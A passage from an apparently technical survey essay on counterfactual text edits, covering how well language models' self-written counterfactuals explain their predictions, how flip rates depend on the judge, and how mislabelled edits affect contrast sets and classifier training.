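In one of the problems, someone fills a box with sweets. The weight starts at 2 pounds, triples, rises by 2 pounds and then doubles to 16. A Llama model solved this correctly. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 in a new conversation. Changing only the starting weight, to 3.5 pounds, would have given 25.

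### Flipping the prediction or editing little

An edit can pass the test but explain very little. In one example from Madsen and colleagues, a review calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly awful and complains about its American look and the hero's Irish accent. Llama 2 was told to make as few edits as possible, but it replaced nearly the whole review with praise. The model classified the new version as positive, so the explanation counted as a success, although it shows only that the model can tell praise from complaint.

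Measuring how much of an edit was unnecessary requires knowing the smallest edit that would have worked, and nobody can search every possible text for it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got round this by using tables with two to four columns and turning each row into a sentence. One table combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education, which gives 1,920 descriptions of a person. They had each model predict for every description whether the person earned more than $50,000, so they could look up the nearest one with the other prediction. If x* is that nearest description, the unnecessary part of an edit x′ is

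excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

They scaled d so that the largest possible distance within a table is 1. Two other tables described houses and heart patients.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models flipped 97% of their income predictions on average. OpenAI's o3 flipped every prediction on all three tables, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. This is a safe answer, but it doesn't tell the owner how much larger the house would have to be.

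When the models were asked for the smallest edit that would work, the average flip rate on the income table fell to 36%. The successful edits were now close to the boundary, but most edits did not cross it. Across all models and tables, the share of edits that matched a smallest successful one rose only from 2.9% to 14.9%.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Unstable predictions were not the main cause, because 91.4% of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Difficulty with the distance measure was not the cause either, at least for o3, which picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. They then read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B produces before it answers. In these texts, the model never tried to work out how it would classify the edited description, and it often referred to the boundary of some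 other model that it couldn't inspect. Instructing it to predict its own answer raised its flip rate on houses only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

A program such as MiCE doesn't need this ability, since it runs the classifier on each candidate and discards the failures. In these tests the language model has one attempt and no feedback. Real texts can also be edited in far more ways than a table with four columns, so finding the smallest edit that changes the prediction is probably even harder.

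### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six tasks. The larger model had the higher flip rate in 12 of the 18 comparisons, the smaller one in five, and one was a tie. These results mostly contradict their statement that smaller models tended to produce successful edits more often.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues examined size more systematically in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). They ran the three-step test on four LLaMA-3 models and six Qwen-2.5 models, using full-length film reviews and sentence pairs from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have marked the words that justify each label. The table shows flip rates for a plain request and for one that told the model to list the words behind its prediction, then change as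 few of them as possible.

| Model and parameters | Reviews: plain request | Reviews: words listed first | Sentence pairs: plain request | Sentence pairs: words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 1 billion | 3.0% | 3.5% | 22.4% | 10.8% |
| LLaMA, 3 billion | 43.7% | 46.2% | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 79.9% | 93.5% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA, 70 billion | 82.4% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
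| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 11.6% | 52.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 21.6% | 28.6% | 55.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.8% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 80.9% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 92.0% | 82.4% | 94.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94.0% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 92.0% |

The rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher flip rate. Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate. The correlation between model size and closeness to the original text was much weaker, at 0.32.

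The 12 points are an average of very uneven gains. On film reviews with the plain request, LLaMA gained 77 points over the three doublings from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but only 2.5 points over the next three doublings. Qwen hardly changed between 32 and 72 billion. The estimate doesn't extend to larger models, also because a flip rate can't exceed 100%.

Poor classification may also explain the lowest scores. A small model that classifies almost every review as positive will rarely change its answer, however good its edits are, and the three-step test can't distinguish a bad editor from a bad classifier.

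*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely, lowered the success of self-written counterfactuals by 1.5% on average. Some large quantised models wrote worse counterfactuals than smaller models at full precision.

### What happens when the model names its reasons first

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of each model's changes fell within the words that people had marked as evidence. Larger models tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.78), and listing the words first gave the best score in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

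They report that listing the words first lowered the flip rate, and conclude that the edits then reflected the structure of the prompt more than what drives the model. The table only partly supports this. Compared with the plain request, listing the words first raised the flip rate in 11 of the 20 combinations and lowered it in nine, and the averages were almost equal, at 62.9% and 61.8%. It did give a lower average than a third kind of request, in which the model edited the text in the same conversation as its first prediction (65.4%). The three largest Qwen models showed the clearest drops, with flip rates falling on both tasks by up to 11 points.

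For those three models, the edits moved towards the evidence people had marked but flipped fewer predictions. Asking for reasons may lead a model to list the words a human reader would name, and then to change what the text means to people instead of what its own prediction depends on. But the edits also became smaller in all six cases. A long review contains many opinions, so changing only a few listed words may leave too much of the original opinion in place.

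Human labels for the edited texts, which Kalyvas and colleagues' three measures don't include, would help separate the two explanations. If readers say the opinion has reversed but the model's prediction hasn't changed, the edit changed the meaning without changing what the prediction depends on. If readers also think the opinion is the same, the edit was too small. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because the largest LLaMA model flipped more of its predictions on film reviews after listing words, and its edits were smaller and fell more often on the marked evidence.

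Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried a similar request, also with mixed results. The request lowered Llama-3.3-70B's flip rate on decisions about people from 90% to 47%. They also report a rise from 0% to 72% for Mistral-Small-24B on mathematics, but this figure is doubtful because two numbers in their table may have been swapped. The table gives that model 74% in a new conversation and 1% in the same one, while every other model did better on mathematics in the same conversation.

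### Is the flip rate a measure of faithfulness?

Madsen et al. and Kalyvas et al. call the flip rate "faithfulness", a word that usually refers to how well an explanation reflects what drives a prediction. A flip shows only that the edit was enough to change the prediction. In one example from Madsen et al., Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software job, then accepts the same CV with the biology degree changed to one in computer science. They infer that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection. The flip shows that the degree made a difference, but ten more years of experience might also have changed the decision.

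The test also can't show that a model used any knowledge of itself. Madsen and colleagues concede that a model could pass by imitating people twice, first writing what a person would call a complaint and then classifying it as a person would. Their results for Llama 2 are compatible with this, since it made little difference whether the instructions referred to how "you" or "a human" would classify the text.

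A model could therefore pass the test on every review without revealing a shortcut, such as the reliance on scores that MiCE's edits exposed. Measuring the share of edits that fall on human-marked evidence would not expose the shortcut either. If the people who marked the evidence ignored the scores, that share might be higher for a model that never edits them.

An edit can also pass the test whether or not either prediction is right. In an example that Kalyvas and colleagues use to illustrate their prompts, the model answers that "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside". This is wrong because the animal need not be a dog. The model then changes "An animal" to "A cat" and correctly answers "no". This edit passes the test, but the gold label was "no" both times, so the edit corrected an error, as MiCE's edit about the nervous passenger did.

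Limiting the size of the edit makes the flip rate more informative. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) allowed only one changed word in most of their tests, because a model that edits too many words can look more faithful than it is. Under this limit, a 13-billion-parameter model flipped 30.3% of its predictions of tweet sentiment.

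The researchers then trained the model on explanations built from its own behaviour. A program hid each word of a tweet in turn to find the one that most affected the prediction, and the model supplied a replacement suited to the other label. The flip rate rose to 59.5%. Training on the tweets' correct labels instead left it at 27.0%, so more practice at the task did not have the same effect. The method failed on SNLI, where the flip rate fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

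A single run can also mislead, because many language models give different answers to the same input from run to run. An edit might appear to flip a prediction that would have changed on a second run anyway. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this variation.

### Do self-explanations help people predict the model?

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with other inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

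With about 700 predictions in each condition, the gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct answers and could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, which is worrying. One participant predicted correctly without the explanation, then read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

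Language models given the same prediction task gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two models and 30 for the weaker. But the model judge's predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time, so its gains are poor evidence of what people would learn. The explanations were also prose rather than edited texts. An edited text might help people more because it gives a definite case, or less because it gives only one.

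### Tests on newer models

The evidence from newer models is more favourable to self-explanations, though it too concerns mostly prose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

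(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, for example, the score is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Larger Qwen models scored higher, but the closed models showed no clear trend with size, which fits the flattening in Kalyvas and colleagues' results.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. This result is better evidence for that than a flip rate, because it compares the model with an outside explainer.

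But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the car was heading for the women instead, it swerved into the men, so the men died both times. A counterfactual edit that swapped the sexes would have revealed this inconsistency, which the written explanation hid.

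In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a given edit would change their answer. They inserted a short misleading statement into a mathematics problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, but both had said the edit would make no difference. This is only one example, but it comes from models much stronger than those in the earlier tests. A model that can't predict the effect of an edit it has been shown will also have trouble choosing the smallest edit that would change its answer.

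Training improves such forecasts. Zeng and colleagues raised the overall scores of models from three open families, but they doubt that the gains consistently come from special access to the models' own workings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on the measured effects of edits to their prompts, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompt not covered in training.

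To measure those effects, Karvonen and colleagues ran the model 30 times on each version of a prompt. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They point out that anyone with access to a model can run the edited prompt instead of asking the model what the edit would do. The same test works for an edit that a model offers as an explanation, and it takes only a few more queries.

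## Where are the three confused, and what errors follow?

Researchers often use the same name for edited texts that should be treated differently. Sometimes this is only loose wording, but it can also lead them to compare a prediction with the wrong label, blame an editing program for a classifier's mistake, or train a classifier on false labels.

### Different edits under one name

El Zini and Awad (2022) state in the first footnote of *Beyond Model Interpretability* that they use "contrastive", "counterfactual" and "recourse" interchangeably. Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision, such as a bank telling an applicant to earn more. But Ross and colleagues note that not all contrastive explanations are counterfactual, because some take forms other than an edited text.

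Treating an explanation as recourse overstates what an edit shows. El Zini and Awad imagine a company that runs a sentiment classifier on customers' comments. They argue that an edited comment with a positive label can "prescribe a workable strategy" for improving feedback. But if replacing "slow" with "quick" flips the prediction, the company has learned how that word affects the classifier's prediction, not whether quicker service would have satisfied the customer.

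El Zini and Awad also describe contrast sets as "carefully manufactured as adversarial attacks", although Gardner and colleagues called the two almost opposites. Someone who took the description literally could badly misread a score. BERT correctly labelled 84.2% of the experts' film-review edits, all of which were meant to reverse the opinion. Researchers usually score an attack against the original label, which would put BERT's accuracy at 15.8% because its correct answers would count as successful attacks.

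*Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha, 2022) cites the contrast-set paper in its section on counterfactual explanations, to support the claim that such explanations can estimate a causal effect. But a model's results on a contrast set measure the effect of a concept only if the edits changed that concept alone. An expert who reverses the opinion in a film review may change remarks about the acting, the plot and the pace together.

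*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* uses three incompatible criteria for counterfactuals. Its formal definition requires the edit to change the model's prediction. An appendix adds that a counterfactual should ideally change the human label too. A table of human-written counterfactuals includes Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, which don't have to change any prediction. Edit B, which replaced "gripping" with "riveting", meets the definition but not the appendix's ideal. Edit C ("should have been gripping") could appear in the table but fails the definition.

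*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) also calls contrast sets "expert-annotated" counterfactuals. This does little harm here, because the paper uses the texts to test classifiers and compares the predictions with the new gold labels.

Madsen and colleagues say that MiCE chooses its target label by inverting the gold label, but it actually targets the label that the classifier ranked second. With two labels, this difference matters when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it labels a positive review negative. Inverting the gold label would give "negative", which is already the prediction, so there would be nothing to search for. MiCE instead looks for an edit that makes the prediction positive, and that edit may show what misled the classifier.

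### Counterfactuals in fairness tests

Fairness researchers use "counterfactual" for an edit that should leave the gold label unchanged. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers that detect toxic comments, which may learn to treat any mention of a particular religion as a sign of abuse. To check for this, they had LaMDA, a Google language model, rewrite comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one comment, headscarves became yarmulkes and "Muslim woman" became "Jewish man".

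Human raters then checked each rewrite that passed the automatic filters. Fryer and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, kept enough of the original's meaning and deserved the same label. If the classifier's prediction changes between the original and an accepted rewrite, the classifier may be at fault.

An accepted rewrite that turns a correct prediction into a wrong one is an adversarial example by the usual definition. A good classifier should therefore have a flip rate close to zero on accepted pairs, whereas a program that explains predictions is designed to reach 100%. The stricter definition of a counterfactual, which requires the gold label to change, would exclude every pair that Fryer and colleagues accepted. An explanation program such as MiCE would be a poor source of pairs like theirs, because it searches until the prediction changes.

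Here too, a smaller edit can be a worse test. A long comment may refer to a religion several times, and a rewrite that removes only the first reference leaves the others in place. Fryer and colleagues therefore reject edit distance as the measure of quality and have people rate how well each rewrite preserves the original meaning.

An identity swap can change the gold label. If the task were to sort comments by the religion they discuss, changing "Muslim" to "Jewish" would change the correct answer. Even for toxicity, a rewrite could remove an insult along with the reference to a group, and a changed prediction would then be correct. The raters therefore have to check the label.

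### Whose label has flipped?

Hong and Roth define the label flip rate as the share of edited questions for which a model's answer differs from its answer to the original. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues define it in *Truth or Twist?* as the share of edits that change the gold label. Both cite the same 2021 paper by Ge and colleagues for the measure.

Other definitions leave the question open. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) describes counterfactuals as minimal changes that "flip a model's prediction". If one model writes the edits and another classifies them, this wording doesn't specify which model's prediction must flip. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual as an input with a different label, without specifying who or what assigns that label.

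The survey's formula for validity allows the judge of whether the label has changed to be a person, a separately trained classifier or several models voting. Of the nine methods in its table that prompt a language model, two used human judges, two used a single BERT-type classifier, and one combined four language models. The other four didn't report validity. Because the judges differ, the published flip rates measure different things and are not a sound basis for ranking these methods.

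*Truth or Twist?* shows how much flip rates depend on the judge. The table gives the rates for edits that the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote with the prompting method FIZLE, based on 45 texts from each dataset.

| Judge | AG News | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the edits | 62.2% | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| BERT, trained on the task | 31.1% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Phi4-14B | 66.7% | 93.3% | 66.7% |
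| Mistral-Large | 64.4% | 88.9% | 60.0% |
| People | 80.0% | 62.2% | 100.0% |

Human labels changed far more often than BERT's predictions on the news items, but less often than every model's predictions on the film-review sentences. No fixed correction could therefore convert a model's figure into a human one.

BERT's 31.1% is useful for explaining BERT because it is close to how often BERT changes its answer, but someone who wants training data needs the human figure. People judged that 36 of the 45 news items had a new label, while BERT gave a new label to only 14, so in at least 22 cases people saw a change and BERT did not. If the people were right, these edits are useful test items because they expose over-stability in BERT, not failures of the program that wrote them.

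The formula in *Truth or Twist?* adds a further complication:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ′) ≠ y(xᵢ) ]

Here f is the judge. The formula compares the judge's label for the edited text with the gold label of the original, so it measures neither a change of prediction nor a change of gold label. If the judge had already misclassified the original, the text could count as flipped without any edit. Llama3-8B, one of the judges, had an F1 score (a measure related to accuracy) of 51% on SNLI, so roughly half of the unedited pairs would count as flipped.

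The human figures are doubtful as well. Participants read that the study was about how people "simulate model behavior", and were then asked to choose the most appropriate label. Some may have guessed what a model would answer, which is not a gold label. Participants also judged that every SNLI edit had changed the label, for all five models and both prompting methods. This result is hard to reconcile with the moderate agreement between participants. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords swayed the participants.

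One of their examples shows that an edit can leave a text with no clear label. Llama3-70B tried to turn a baseball report into a business story. In the result, the pitcher Randy Johnson strikes out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters" and ends a losing streak in the stock market, but the Arizona Diamondbacks still beat the New York Mets. The model that judged this text alternated between sport and business before choosing business. A program that records this as a flip hides the fact that the text makes sense as neither a sports report nor a business report.

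### The same edits with three flip rates

The invented film review is a small example of the problem. Suppose a program built to explain the first classifier in the table makes five edited versions of "The film was gripping from start to finish", each meant to be negative. The second classifier is stronger and might serve as an outside judge.

| Edit | Explained classifier | Second classifier | Readers |
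|---|---|---|---|
| A: The film was boring from start to finish | negative | negative | negative |
| B: The movie was riveting from start to finish | negative | positive | positive |
| C: The film should have been gripping from start to finish | positive | positive | negative |
| D: The film was absorbing from start to finish | negative | positive | positive |
| E: The film was gripping from first to last | negative | positive | positive |
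| Flip rate | 80% | 20% | 40% |

The program looks good at finding explanations, because four of its five edits changed the prediction. But readers would call only two of the five edited reviews negative, so it looks like a poor source of negative reviews for training.

An automatic filter could make matters worse. If a developer keeps the four edits that flipped the explained classifier and labels them all negative, three of the labels are wrong. The filter also discards Edit C, from which the classifier could have learned something new. Filtering with the second classifier leaves only Edit A, which is correctly labelled but which both classifiers already get right. According to the survey, some researchers remove edits when a strong model doesn't predict the intended label. This catches mislabelled texts, but it also removes correctly labelled texts that are hard for that model.

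### When an attack program competes as an explainer

Since attack programs and explanation programs both change predictions, researchers sometimes compare them directly. In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Fern and Pope (2021) used the attack programs BERT-Attack and HotFlip, as well as their own program, CLOSS, to generate counterfactuals. They chose 100 short film reviews for which all three programs had flipped the prediction by changing at most 15% of the text. Eight people ranked the edits by grammatical correctness (1 was best). CLOSS averaged 1.54, BERT-Attack 1.68 and HotFlip 2.50.

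The comparison is fair for grammar. But the ranking did not measure whether an edit reversed the reviewer's opinion, so it can't distinguish an edit that changes "gripping" to "boring" from one that changes it to "riveting".

Scoring texts on sentiment change would favour counterfactual generators over adversarial attacks. In *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2020) had people compare their program's texts with those of an adversarial attack. El Zini and Awad list sentiment change among the qualities that people rated. An attack is supposed to preserve the sentiment, so a successful one should score low on this measure.

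No single set of correct answers could settle such comparisons. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues point out in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* that counterfactual edits have no universal ground truth and that different editors can behave very differently.

Contrast sets can also be scored as if they were adversarial attacks. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, the paper that introduced FIZLE, tests language models' edits as contrast sets, and its table marks lower classifier accuracy and consistency as better. On SNLI, the classifier's accuracy was 86.25% on the original texts, 57.4% on GPT-3.5's edits and 80.6% on GPT-4o's, so GPT-3.5, the weaker language model, wrote the better contrast set by this standard.

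Wrong labels also lower a classifier's measured accuracy. If GPT-3.5 more often failed to write texts that matched the intended labels, accuracy on its set would fall, and the set would be rated better for containing more mistakes. Low accuracy on a contrast set is interesting only if someone has checked the labels.

The same paper includes a prompt for a more challenging text "while keeping the ground truth label the same". If every edit in a set keeps its label, a classifier that ignores the edits gets a perfect consistency score whenever it labels the pivot correctly, so the set can detect over-sensitivity but not over-stability.

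### Which label does an edit need in training?

An edited example should enter the training data with a new label if the edit changed the gold label, and with the original label otherwise. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain that edits that keep the label discourage over-sensitivity, while edits that change it discourage over-stability.

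Training on an edited text with the wrong label reinforces the error that the edit should have corrected. If a developer adds "The movie was riveting from start to finish" as a negative review because the classifier called it negative, training reinforces the classifier's mistake. Similarly, MiCE changed "7/10" to "4/10" in a film review, and labelling the result "negative" would strengthen the classifier's reliance on scores, even if the prose still reads as praise. The opposite mistake is to keep the original label after an attack has changed the text's meaning. TextFooler turned "beautifully articulated" into "terribly jointed", and a classifier that trains on this text as a positive review learns to overlook an insult.

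Simple editing programs often fail to produce the intended label. Howard and colleagues cite a review complaining that a film is so far from its source that "it's amazing they had the guts to call it Wuthering Heights". One program replaced "amazing" with its near-opposite, "unimpressive", to make the review positive, but it is still a complaint. In another example, the writer "unfortunately" had to rent a games console but can't wait to buy the game. Changing "unfortunately" to "fortunately" was meant to make the review negative but made it more positive. Adding either edited review to a training set with its intended label would mislabel it.

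Language models make fewer mistakes of this kind on easy tasks. On harder ones, they are limited by their own ability to do the task. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found this in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* when they tested relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related. A model that can't recognise the relation can't reliably detect whether its edit has changed it.

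Researchers still use one set of edits for both purposes. iFlip's edits aim to change a classifier's prediction, but in 2026 Wang, Wang and Feldhus also tested them as training data, where the gold label matters instead.

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested how the choice of labels for edited texts affects a classifier. They trained BERT on 500 original texts, then on the same 500 plus an edited version of each. Five language models wrote the edits and seven judge models labelled each writer's edits, giving 35 combinations. On AG News, accuracy on ordinary test items rose in all 35, from 76.6% to between 77.4% and 88.1%. But accuracy on edited news items with human labels fell in all 35, from 30.7% to between 23.5% and 30.1%.

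The rise may have little to do with the edits, since the augmented training sets were twice as large. A comparison with 500 additional ordinary texts would have tested this. The fall is also hard to interpret, because random guessing among four topics would give 25%. Like the baseball report, some edited items may have no clear topic. The human labels also have the problems described above.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that judges closer to people produce better training labels, but their AG News results suggest the opposite. Averaged over the five writers, accuracy on ordinary items was 86.6% with labels from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and 84.7% with labels from Phi4, even though RoBERTa's flip rates were generally much further from the human ones than Phi4's were. RoBERTa had trained on AG News, so it probably follows that dataset's conventions, and following them raises accuracy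 on the ordinary test.

### Why correctly labelled edits may not help

Counterfactually augmented data can fail even when its labels are right. Joshi and He give an SNLI example whose premise describes a woman whose two children are eating a pizza. The hypothesis, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes the hypothesis a contradiction. A classifier trained on both versions can learn that the verb matters. But "two" appears in both versions, with opposite labels, so the classifier may learn to ignore numbers. It would then miss the contradiction if someone changed "two" to "three".

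They make the argument precise with a simple linear model. Each text has real features, whose link to the label always holds, and shortcuts, whose link may disappear in new data. If editors change all the real features and leave the shortcuts unchanged, each shortcut occurs equally with both labels and the model learns to ignore it. If they change only some of the real features, the model also learns to ignore the real features they left unchanged.

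Let a be the share of the real signal that the editors change (in their notation, the squared length of one part of a vector of length 1). Under their assumptions, the average squared difference between the trained model's output and that of an ideal model is

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

Without any edited texts, the difference is 1/6. If the editors change 40% of the signal, the difference is about 0.21, so the edits make the model worse. If they change 80%, it is about 0.06, so the edits help. At 50%, the difference is the same as without edited texts. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 77%, which doesn't follow from their stated assumptions, but the argument works with either figure.

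They then tested the idea on the crowd workers' SNLI edits. They sorted the edits by type, trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, and tested each trained model on several types. Each training set had 1,400 examples, as did a comparison set of ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Quantity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
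| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.3 |

Training on examples edited by inserting words improved results on that type of edit but lowered them on every other type in the table, by more than 14 points for negation. Training on examples with whole phrases replaced lowered results less, probably because such replacements cover a wider range of changes.

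The results were better on BoolQ, the collection of yes/no questions. Classifiers trained on data that included word-replacement edits did better than those trained on ordinary data on all five types of edit tested. Training on narrow edits therefore doesn't always harm a classifier, and the effect depends on the task.

Edits of many types helped more than edits of one, but their advantage over ordinary pairs shrank as the amount of data grew. When models were trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, these edits beat ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa, the stronger of the two pretrained models, also gained less than BERT. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 60.2% with the edits and 59.7% with ordinary pairs, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa's was 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from ordinary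 data what it was meant to learn from the edits.

The edits can strengthen a shortcut. In SNLI, sentences that contain "no" or "not" are often contradictions. This link was stronger in the crowd workers' edits than in the original data, apparently because workers who had to write a contradiction also used negation. On a test that adds an irrelevant negation to each sentence pair, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on the edits.

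Accuracy gains need cautious interpretation when a classifier is trained on one set of human edits and tested on another. Howard and colleagues trained classifiers on the crowd workers' film-review edits and on longer, looser rewrites by a language model. Training on the crowd workers' edits led to higher accuracy on human-written edits, including the experts' contrast set, but the looser rewrites led to higher accuracy on most of the tests with product reviews, business reviews and tweets. Part of the gain on the contrast set may therefore come from the classifier having learned how people edit film reviews.

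### Correcting one error and causing the other

A classifier trained only on edits that keep the label may learn to ignore small edits even when they change the correct label, an error called over-stability. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off in BERT, which became more vulnerable to antonyms after training on synonym swaps. They say theirs is the first study of the trade-off for language. Earlier work on images found that adding training data could reduce over-stability but was not enough to prevent both it and the opposite error, over-sensitivity to edits that keep the label.

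A developer who treats all small edits as adversarial examples would miss this damage. She would see far fewer successful synonym attacks and conclude that the classifier had become more reliable. But the damage appears only on edits that change the gold label, which ordinary attack benchmarks try to exclude.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is balanced adversarial training, which trains the model to represent a text and its synonym version similarly and to keep its representation of the antonym version apart. They report that this improves resistance to attacks that use either kind of edit. The method relies on knowing which edits changed the gold label. An antonym that leaves the label unchanged, or a supposed synonym that reverses it, would push the representations in the wrong direction.

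### One pool of edits, selected separately

Researchers often justify an editing program by saying it serves both explanation and robustness. The survey recommends a varied set of counterfactuals because it shows users different reasons for a prediction and also provides training data. Success at one purpose can then be mistaken for evidence of success at the other. For example, a high flip rate on the explained classifier doesn't show that the edits have the right labels for training.

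The two uses can still share a pool of edits if someone selects from it separately for each, as Polyjuice's users do. From the five edits of the invented review, a developer explaining the prediction would pick from A, B, D and E, which flipped it. Someone looking for adversarial examples would keep B, D and E, where readers still see praise. All five can be used for training with the readers' labels, two as negative reviews and three as positive.

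The pool can't supply a contrast set, though, because the program wrote it to change one classifier's prediction.
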